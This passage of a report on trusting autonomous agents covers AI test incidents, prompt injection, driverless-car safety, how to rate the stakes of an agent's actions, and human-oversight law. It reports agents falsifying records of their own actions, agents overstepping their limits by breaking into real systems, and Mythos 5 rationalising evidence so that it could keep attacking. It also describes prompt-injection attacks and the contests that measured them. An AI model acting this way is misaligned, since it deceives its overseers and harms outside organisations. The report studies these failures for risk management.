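The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained false passages, all of them small. An organisation that plans to rely on such records therefore needs ones that the agent cannot alter. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The broad sequence of events seems well supported, but the exact counts are estimates.

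### Misreading the situation

An agent with a sensible goal can still do harm if it is wrong about where it is or what it has permission to do. Anthropic found four such incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, across four Claude models and seven test runs. The agents were given a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake, and the agents broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth in its September assessment.

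Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It went on to download user data and delete records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, then concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it eventually realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped in only about one run in twenty. The original run alone would have given far too favourable an impression of the model.

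Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published malicious software in a public repository that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had changed its view. Copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that allowed it to continue.

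Giving an agent better information can fix a simple misunderstanding. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But better information would not have been enough for Mythos 5, which kept going after most of the clues.

These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The incidents happened in tests that asked the agents to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a UK evaluation found that OpenAI's agents, as well as Anthropic's, took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

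### Hostile instructions hidden in inputs

A language-model agent receives both its employer's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If a customer's complaint includes a sentence telling the agent to approve every later request from the same address, the agent may treat that sentence as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The injected text can be in an email, a web page or an attached document, and the employee who assigned the task may never see it.

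A fraudster can also exploit a fixed-rule agent, for instance by staying just below a $50 limit, but cannot talk it into following a new rule. Nobody has yet made language models immune to such persuasion. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 people in a contest had launched more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once.

Low failure rates can mislead here, because an attacker can try again. In an earlier and broader contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, about 3.4% of attempts to make agents misbehave succeeded, or 62,000 of 1.8 million (Gray Swan, 2025). If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who tried 50 times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Tests on ordinary complaints would not reveal this weakness, because ordinary customers do not search for wording that makes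 the agent misbehave.

### Driverless cars

Despite these failures, one learning agent already runs without a human operator in a job where mistakes can kill. The driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, use learned models to recognise what is around them and predict how it will move. In September 2026 they completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

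By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
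| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

Waymo took the human figures from police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles. It left out freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of those to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

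Independent research by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller figure. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

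The evidence comes only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers as a whole are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three at the human rate.

A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district said violations had continued after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. The crash statistics had not shown that the cars were breaking this rule, which a programmer could write in one line.

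Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they meet something confusing, but the company says the staff do not steer and the car remains in control. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and some cars stood still in the road. An arrangement that relies on occasional human help can fail when many agents need it at the same time.

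Waymo shows that an organisation can gather enough evidence to let a learning agent do a dangerous task unsupervised. It has restricted the cars to known areas and counted errors that are hard to miss. It can also compare them with a measured human error rate, which few offices have for their own staff. The 271 million miles cover many versions of the software, so they partly reflect how well the company tests its changes. A shop that buys a language model and tries it on 300 complaints has little of this, although it could start by measuring how often its own employees get refunds wrong.

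### What learning changes, and what it leaves alone

A learning agent's test results can stop holding when the supplier updates the model, its memory grows, training continues or customers start asking for different things. Anyone who relies on a result needs to know which model, instructions, tools and stored memory it applies to.

Errors are also harder to spot than they were with MiDAS. If a learning agent gets 1% of its refunds wrong, about four in five random samples of twenty refunds will contain no mistakes. The wrong refunds may have little in common, and each may come with a plausible explanation.

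Most reported failures are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The most common complaint, in 43% of reports, was overeagerness, and 17% involved destructive actions. Nobody verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so the collection shows typical failures but not how often agents fail. Some failures also involve concealment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, lists 44 so far, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception.

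An error does the same harm whether the agent follows fixed rules or learned its behaviour. A wrong $40 refund costs the shop $40 whether a manager's rule or a trained model approved it, and a false accusation of fraud does the same damage to the person accused. Fixed rules are not always safe to leave alone, and learned behaviour is not always unsafe. MiDAS followed fixed rules and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, while Waymo's learned system has a better injury record than human drivers. An agent that learns needs more testing, and more often, but how good the results have to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

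## Rating what is at stake in each action

A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds should rate each of the agent's actions separately. To deal with one broken kettle, the agent might read the customer's order, write a note in the file, email an apology and send $40. An employee can fix a mistake in the note in a minute, but money sent to a fraudster is probably gone. A single rating for the whole agent would make the shop either too cautious about the note or too careless about the payment.

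Organisations can't judge the stakes from the model's name either. Safin and Balta point out that the same model may only be able to read a database in one deployment but be able to change it in another. When Anthropic studied how its customers use agents, it had Claude score individual tool calls for risk, from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (it could cause substantial harm). Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, deploying fixes to live websites 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic warns that the low averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

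### Six factors

The stakes of an action depend mostly on six factors: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, how long it would go unnoticed, whether an outsider could provoke it, and whether the person harmed could appeal. Suppose the shop's agent can also close accounts it flags for suspected fraud.

| Factor | Paying a $40 refund | Closing a customer's account |
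|---|---|---|
| Severity | The shop loses $40 | The customer loses store credit and warranty records |
| Reversibility | The shop can ask for the money back but will rarely get it | The shop can reopen the account, but the customer may have missed a deadline for returns |
| People affected | Usually one | Everyone who fits the same suspicious pattern |
| Time before anyone notices | A day, if staff check the accounts each evening | Months, if the customer seldom logs in |
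| Hostile inputs | Fraudsters write some of the complaints | Few outsiders gain from a closure |
| Appeal | The shop bears the loss, so nobody needs one | The customer needs one, and can no longer log in to ask |

The refund is harder to reverse and more attractive to fraudsters, but a wrong closure is probably worse. Adding up six scores would hide this, because a good score on one factor doesn't cancel a bad score on another. The right to appeal against MiDAS, for example, did not make its false accusations less severe.

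Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. The framework separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the agent's field can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether people can reverse those actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, whether an outside company supplies the agent, and its exposure to outside systems. Access to outside systems affects both, because an agent connected to the web can leak data to it and read hostile instructions there.

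Separating the likelihood of an error from the loss it would cause is useful because testing provides evidence only about likelihood. A thousand correct bank transfers may show that the next is unlikely to go wrong, but they don't reduce the loss if it does. Reflex and learning agents also differ mostly in how likely they are to make an error.

IMDA's list, which it calls non-exhaustive, has no separate entries for the number of people affected, the time before anyone notices a problem or the chance to appeal. An organisation using the list should add all three, since they account for much of the harm MiDAS did.

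To assess hostile inputs, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. At the shop, a sentence in a complaint could end up in the agent's notes, and a second agent that never deals with customers might read those notes a week later. Fraudsters could therefore influence the second agent's actions too.

### Twelve classes of action

An organisation with hundreds of possible actions can start by sorting them into classes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard the action is to undo. Its lead author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator.

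| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Read | Query transactions, search policies | Nothing to undo |
| A2. Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3. Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Full |
| A4. Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Full |
| A5. Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6. Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
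| A7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8. Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partial |
| A9. Move funds | Release a bank transfer | Irreversible |
| A10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
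| A12. Delegate | Create further agents, give them credentials | Amplifies risk |

The last two classes rank above moving money because they affect the risk of later actions. For example, an agent that raises its own payment limit makes every later payment riskier.

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The reading agent cannot move money, however badly it performs. The assistant sounds safer because a person makes the final decision, but the money is still lost if that person approves a bad transfer without checking it.

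The twelve classes don't cover data leaks, so Hsu and colleagues separately record the sensitivity of the data an agent reads. They accept that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. For example, an unattended agent with access to medical records could do more damage than an assistant drafting $20 transfers.

An action's class also depends on who receives it. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department, and they rate those emails as reversible because the staff who receive them can correct a misdirected one. Reversibility also doesn't determine severity. A $5 refund is irreversible but trivial, whereas wrongly closing a fraud victim's case is semi-reversible and could cost that person their savings. Classifying actions by reversibility is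 a good first step, but the organisation still has to consider the amount and the person affected.

### Three tiers at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, scored every type of internal IT request, or "ticket", before letting an agent handle them. It considered how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA published the case in its framework.

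About 60% of tickets were in the lowest tier, with low severity and full reversibility. These include password resets, access requests and questions about job status. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects, with no engineer involved. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly.

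Another 30% were of moderate severity and only partly reversible, such as correcting how two systems exchange data. For these, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything changes. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these when safeguards improve.

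The company retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The published case shows how to sort actions, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

Dayos describes every action in its lowest tier as reversible, but an attacker who poses as an employee and obtains a password reset can copy files before anyone reverses it. The confirmation step would not help, because the attacker is the person confirming. None of Dayos's three questions covers whether an outsider might want to trigger the action. With that question added, a password reset would probably need either a stronger identity check or a higher tier. Access requests are also hard to place, because Dayos puts them in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting access usually means modifying someone's permissions.

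### Why average error rates mislead

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, there will be about 100 of them, and almost always between 70 and 130, so a shop using the agent can budget for them.

Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 99 batches of 10,000 decisions, but a faulty update causes it to get every decision in the next batch wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%, but a manager who checked any of the first 99 batches would have found no errors.

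Real cases usually lie between these extremes, but even a small correlation between errors has a large effect. If the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the typical variation around 100 grows from about 10 to about 100. A reflex agent with a wrong rule makes correlated errors because it applies the same rule every time. A learning agent can too, because every copy shares the same model and instructions.

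The errors from a shared fault can also all fall on one group. If 100 of the 10,000 complaints concern a kettle recalled as a fire hazard and the agent refuses them all, the error rate is again 1%, but every error affects someone who complained about a dangerous product.

Several agents can also share a fault. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a company whose staff build many agents on one platform. If the platform's credential template grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same fault, and a review of any single agent may miss the common cause. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees build agents on one such platform.

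In August 2025, for example, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using flight records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad and were therefore no longer eligible. It immediately suspended payments to the claimants it identified and asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC suspended 23,794 claims this way and later confirmed that 59% of those claimants, about 14,000, were eligible.

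HMRC says that its staff, not an automated system, made each suspension. But many of the errors had shared causes that would have misled an agent in the same way. The flight records included people who had booked a trip and cancelled it. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border appeared never to have returned. In an earlier pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC moved this check to the end of the process because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it.

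The overall figures showed little sign of a problem. HMRC had correctly predicted that the exercise would affect less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients, and total complaints about the benefit did not rise. Meanwhile, the exercise grew from a few hundred new cases a week to more than 5,000. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the two weeks beginning 13 October it opened another 9,839 cases, compared with the few hundred it would have opened at the August pace.

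### Reversible on paper

A suspended payment looks easy to undo. HMRC told Parliament that it had apologised to eligible families, reinstated their awards and backdated their payments in full. The backdated payments corrected the error in the accounts.

Backdated payments did not undo all the harm to the families. A parent who relies on the money for rent needs it on the day the rent is due, and a backdated payment two months later does not refund an overdraft charge. Some claimants told journalists about financial hardship and the stress of proving where they lived. The letter sent to claimants about trips to most European countries was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, leaving roughly 1,000 families waiting.

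HMRC points out that complaints and compensation stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. That figure is weak evidence of how much harm the suspensions did, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, though it may mean that most families coped.

An organisation should rate an action's reversibility from the point of view of the person a mistake would harm. Hsu and colleagues class placing a hold on money as partly reversible. A week's hold is a nuisance to a large company with other accounts, but it can cause someone with no savings to miss a rent payment, which nobody can undo.

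Sometimes the organisation can redesign the action so that it does less harm. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything. It also limited new cases to 50 a week at first, so a new fault would reach fewer people before someone noticed. Safin and Balta recommend a similar technique for software, which they call write staging. The agent creates a provisional record that takes effect only when a separate step confirms it. The shop could do this by holding each refund for an hour before paying it.

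### Small actions that add up

HMRC also made a mistake too small for most people to notice. After a change to its systems in 2010, it used slightly wrong State Pension figures to calculate some pensioners' tax. Which?'s *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?* puts the average overpayment at around £2 a year per person affected, and the total for 2024–25 at about £2 million. The error may have affected up to 3.1 million pensioners that year, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC apologises for State Pension tax calculation error*.

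The fault that caused the £2 errors lasted about sixteen years, although anyone rating a single error would put it in the lowest tier. HMRC does not automatically repay overpayments below £9.99, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of HMRC's letter to Parliament, so the errors were too small to trigger the usual correction. In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs that the authority was still correcting recent years. Having a person approve each calculation would have been far too expensive, and that person might well have missed a £2 discrepancy. A yearly comparison of the pension figures in the tax system with the amounts actually paid would have been more likely to catch it.

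People can also deliberately split a large action into small ones. A fraudster who knows that the shop examines large refunds can ask for forty-five refunds of $20 instead of one of $900. The shop should rate both the single payment and the total that one customer, or one agent, could extract in a day.

Different actions can also combine to raise the stakes. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can move money, though no single agent can do the whole job. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Anthropic's risk scores could not capture such combinations because Anthropic rated each tool call in isolation. An organisation should rate the individual actions first and then consider the worst result they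 could produce together.

### Planning for the worst plausible loss

An organisation can reasonably plan around the average loss when errors are small, unrelated and easy to correct, like typing mistakes in case notes. It should plan for the worst plausible loss when a single fault could affect many cases, when the person harmed could not recover, or when an attacker can choose which cases the agent sees. It should also do so when it has run too few tests to have encountered rare, serious errors, because the average is then unreliable.

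A rough estimate of the stakes needs two numbers: the most that one action can lose, and how many actions the agent could take before someone or something stops it. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 1% are wrong, it loses an average of $800 over a weekend. But if a wording that fools the agent spreads online on Friday night, the agent could pay thousands of false claims before anyone returns on Monday. With a firm limit of $60,000 a day, 1.5 times the normal total, the shop could lose up to $120,000, or 150 times the average weekend loss. Without the limit, the loss would depend on how many people had seen the trick.

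"Plausible" should cover any outcome the agent's permissions allow, even one that has never happened. Knight Capital's staff had no reason to expect such a loss, but nothing in their trading program prevented it. The term need not cover outcomes the permissions rule out, such as an emptied bank account when the agent can only read public web pages.

Hsu and colleagues apply a similar principle to test results. They propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that states what a particular agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those bounds. The Profile sets minimum conditions, called "floors", such as never attempting a prohibited payment. If the agent fails to meet any floor, nobody can issue the Profile, however high the agent's average score. Under this rule, a bank would reject an agent that attempted an unauthorised transfer, even if it handled 99.9% of cases perfectly.

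Planning for the worst can itself do harm if it delays action. When a bank's system detects a suspicious card payment, it has milliseconds to block it. A wrong block embarrasses a customer at a till, and the bank can lift it with a phone call, although a customer stranded abroad may suffer more. If the system waits for an employee, the money may be gone. The organisation has to compare the worst plausible results of acting and of not acting. For a card block, the comparison usually favours letting the agent act at once.

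## What the law requires before a human is taken out

Some laws require a minimum of human involvement, however low an organisation rates the stakes. A few require a person to make the decision. Others let an agent decide alone but give the person affected a right to have someone review the case. Many only require that someone can control the agent and stop it. An organisation needs to know which of these duties it has, because giving an employee the power to stop an agent doesn't satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision.

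### The EU AI Act: people who can override and stop

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include AI for hiring and other employment decisions, schooling, policing, lending, insurance, biometrics and essential infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it.

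*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
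- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

How far a provider must go depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. Nothing on Article 14's list requires a person to approve individual actions. A system that marks exam papers could run under supervision, as long as a trained person can see what it is doing and stop it. The article also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, but does not have to show that this awareness has any effect.

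The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Police still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match in recorded footage.

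*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An examiner who needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS, as Michigan's consultants wanted, would seem to lack that authority. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend the system and report the problem.

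As of December 2026, these oversight duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from 2 December 2027, and to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission has to write separate requirements for industrial machinery in time for the same August date.

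Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy a hiring system in mid-2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Suppliers of language-model agents may find the exemption hard to keep because they update their models often, although not every update will count as a significant design change.

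### When fixed rules count as AI

The AI Act covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Many reflex agents therefore fall outside the Act, regardless of what kind of decisions they make.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give examples of software outside the definition, such as ordinary spreadsheet software and a database filter that finds last month's customers. A system does not have to keep learning in use to count as AI. A language-model agent with fixed weights is covered, even if the model has a hand-written spending limit around it.

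The boundary only roughly follows the difference between reflex and learning agents. The guidelines include expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs, which draw conclusions from knowledge written down by human specialists. They exclude some systems that use data, such as one that predicts a shop's daily sales from past averages. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, finds no obvious logic in the examples and argues that the guidelines magnify a contradiction already in recital 12. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

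MiDAS would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the agency wrote its logic trees and the computer carried them out. A lawyer could argue that it was covered as an expert system, since it applied investigators' knowledge to reach a conclusion about fraud. The case for calling Robodebt AI is weaker, because its rule was simple arithmetic. The Act treats AI that assesses people's entitlement to public benefits as high-risk, so it would require trained overseers and a stop button for a learning agent doing MiDAS's job, but probably not for MiDAS itself.

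### Systems that keep learning

Regulators usually assess a product before it goes on sale, which works badly if the product then changes itself. The original *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU has two provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use.

Article 15 requires the developer to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data, or reduce it as far as possible. Such a loop could happen with the shop's fraud check, which retrains every night.

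Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a lender's credit-scoring system could keep adjusting its weights within limits that the first assessment covered. If it began using a kind of data that nobody had planned for, the provider might need a new assessment.

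The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company whose software analyses eye scans might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if it still detects disease as accurately on a fixed set of test images. If the company follows the plan, it does not need to apply to the FDA again for that change.

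Both approaches limit how far the agent can move from the tested version, which addresses the problem of test results going out of date. Neither requires a person to check each output. Whether a doctor must also read the scan depends on the use for which the FDA authorised the device, not on the authorised plan.

### Decisions about people in the EU

Data protection law applies to both fixed rules and trained models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. The prohibition applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing of personal data, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.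 The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A late $40 refund would rarely have a significant enough effect.

Article 22 requires a person to be involved before the decision unless one of three exceptions applies. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if that person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The person affected can then at least ask for a human to intervene afterwards, give their side and contest the result.

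Organisations might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee formally confirm whatever the computer recommends. The leading case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data behind her score, and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

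The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that if a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the refusal, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it properly, because it would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

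A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only advice when another does. An organisation should therefore record how often its staff depart from an agent's recommendations. If they rarely do, the recommendations may simply be good, but the organisation would need other evidence that staff examine the cases.

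European data protection regulators gave a fuller test in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Michigan's investigators would have had trouble meeting this standard when they only reapplied the computer's logic trees.

Article 22 of the GDPR would have covered MiDAS if it had operated in the EU. Its fraud findings had legal effects, and in tens of thousands of cases it made them without human involvement. The state could still have passed a law authorising them, since the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as a permissible purpose. That law would have had to let claimants ask for a human to step in, but it would not have had to require human involvement before the accusation. Many of MiDAS's victims never saw the notices, so a right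 they had to exercise themselves might not have helped them.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that they would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until they agree on a text.

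### The United Kingdom's change

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by machine alone, even when none of the three exceptions applies. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

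UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". For most decisions, it now requires a human after the decision instead of before it. A British lender can let an agent refuse loans on its own, but it needs staff who can properly reconsider a refusal when the applicant objects.

### American rules by sector

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Michigan prohibits basing fraud findings solely on computer-identified discrepancies, but that state law covers only one kind of decision. Federal rules vary by sector, and several require control of the system but not human approval of its actions.

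**Automated trading.** The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires stockbrokers to block certain orders before they reach an exchange, including those that exceed preset credit or capital limits and those that appear to be mistakes. Automated trading is too fast for people to approve each order, so the rule relies on software. It applies whether the order was generated by fixed instructions or a trained model. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million, and the SEC penalised the firm for breaking it.

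The EU's 2017 standards for trading algorithms also require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders. Staff must monitor trading as it happens and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem, a standard that Knight's 97 unread emails would not have met.

**Banking.** In April 2026 three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) covers complex quantitative methods such as credit-scoring models. It excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

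The guidance therefore leaves out both the simplest agents and the most independent ones. It covers a bank's statistical model for predicting defaults, but not a hand-written rule that freezes accounts or a language-model agent that moves money. Even for the models it covers, it is not enforceable and never requires a person to approve a model's decisions.

The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded agents, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, and can act against unsafe practices. But they have not provided a specific standard. They plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so in July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents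 in common terms. They worry that if a serious accident comes first, regulators will respond with crude rules that also block useful agents.

**Weapons.** US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Contrary to a common assumption, it does not require a human to approve every attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This includes weapons that follow fixed rules.

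Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could be fatal. Officials can therefore exercise the required judgement when they approve the design, or a commander can do so when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. The directive also requires new testing after changes to a system, which matters most for weapons that learn.

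### The gap for fixed rules

The table compares what these rules demand of people and whether a reflex agent can escape them.

| Rule | What people must do | Covers fixed-rule agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Mostly not |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Confirm each match, two people separately, with some exceptions | Mostly not |
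| GDPR Article 22 | Make significant decisions, or review them on request where an exception applies | Yes |
| UK data protection law | Review most significant automated decisions on request | Yes |
| US market access rule | Set limits that software enforces | Yes |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Nothing binding | Mostly not |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Yes |

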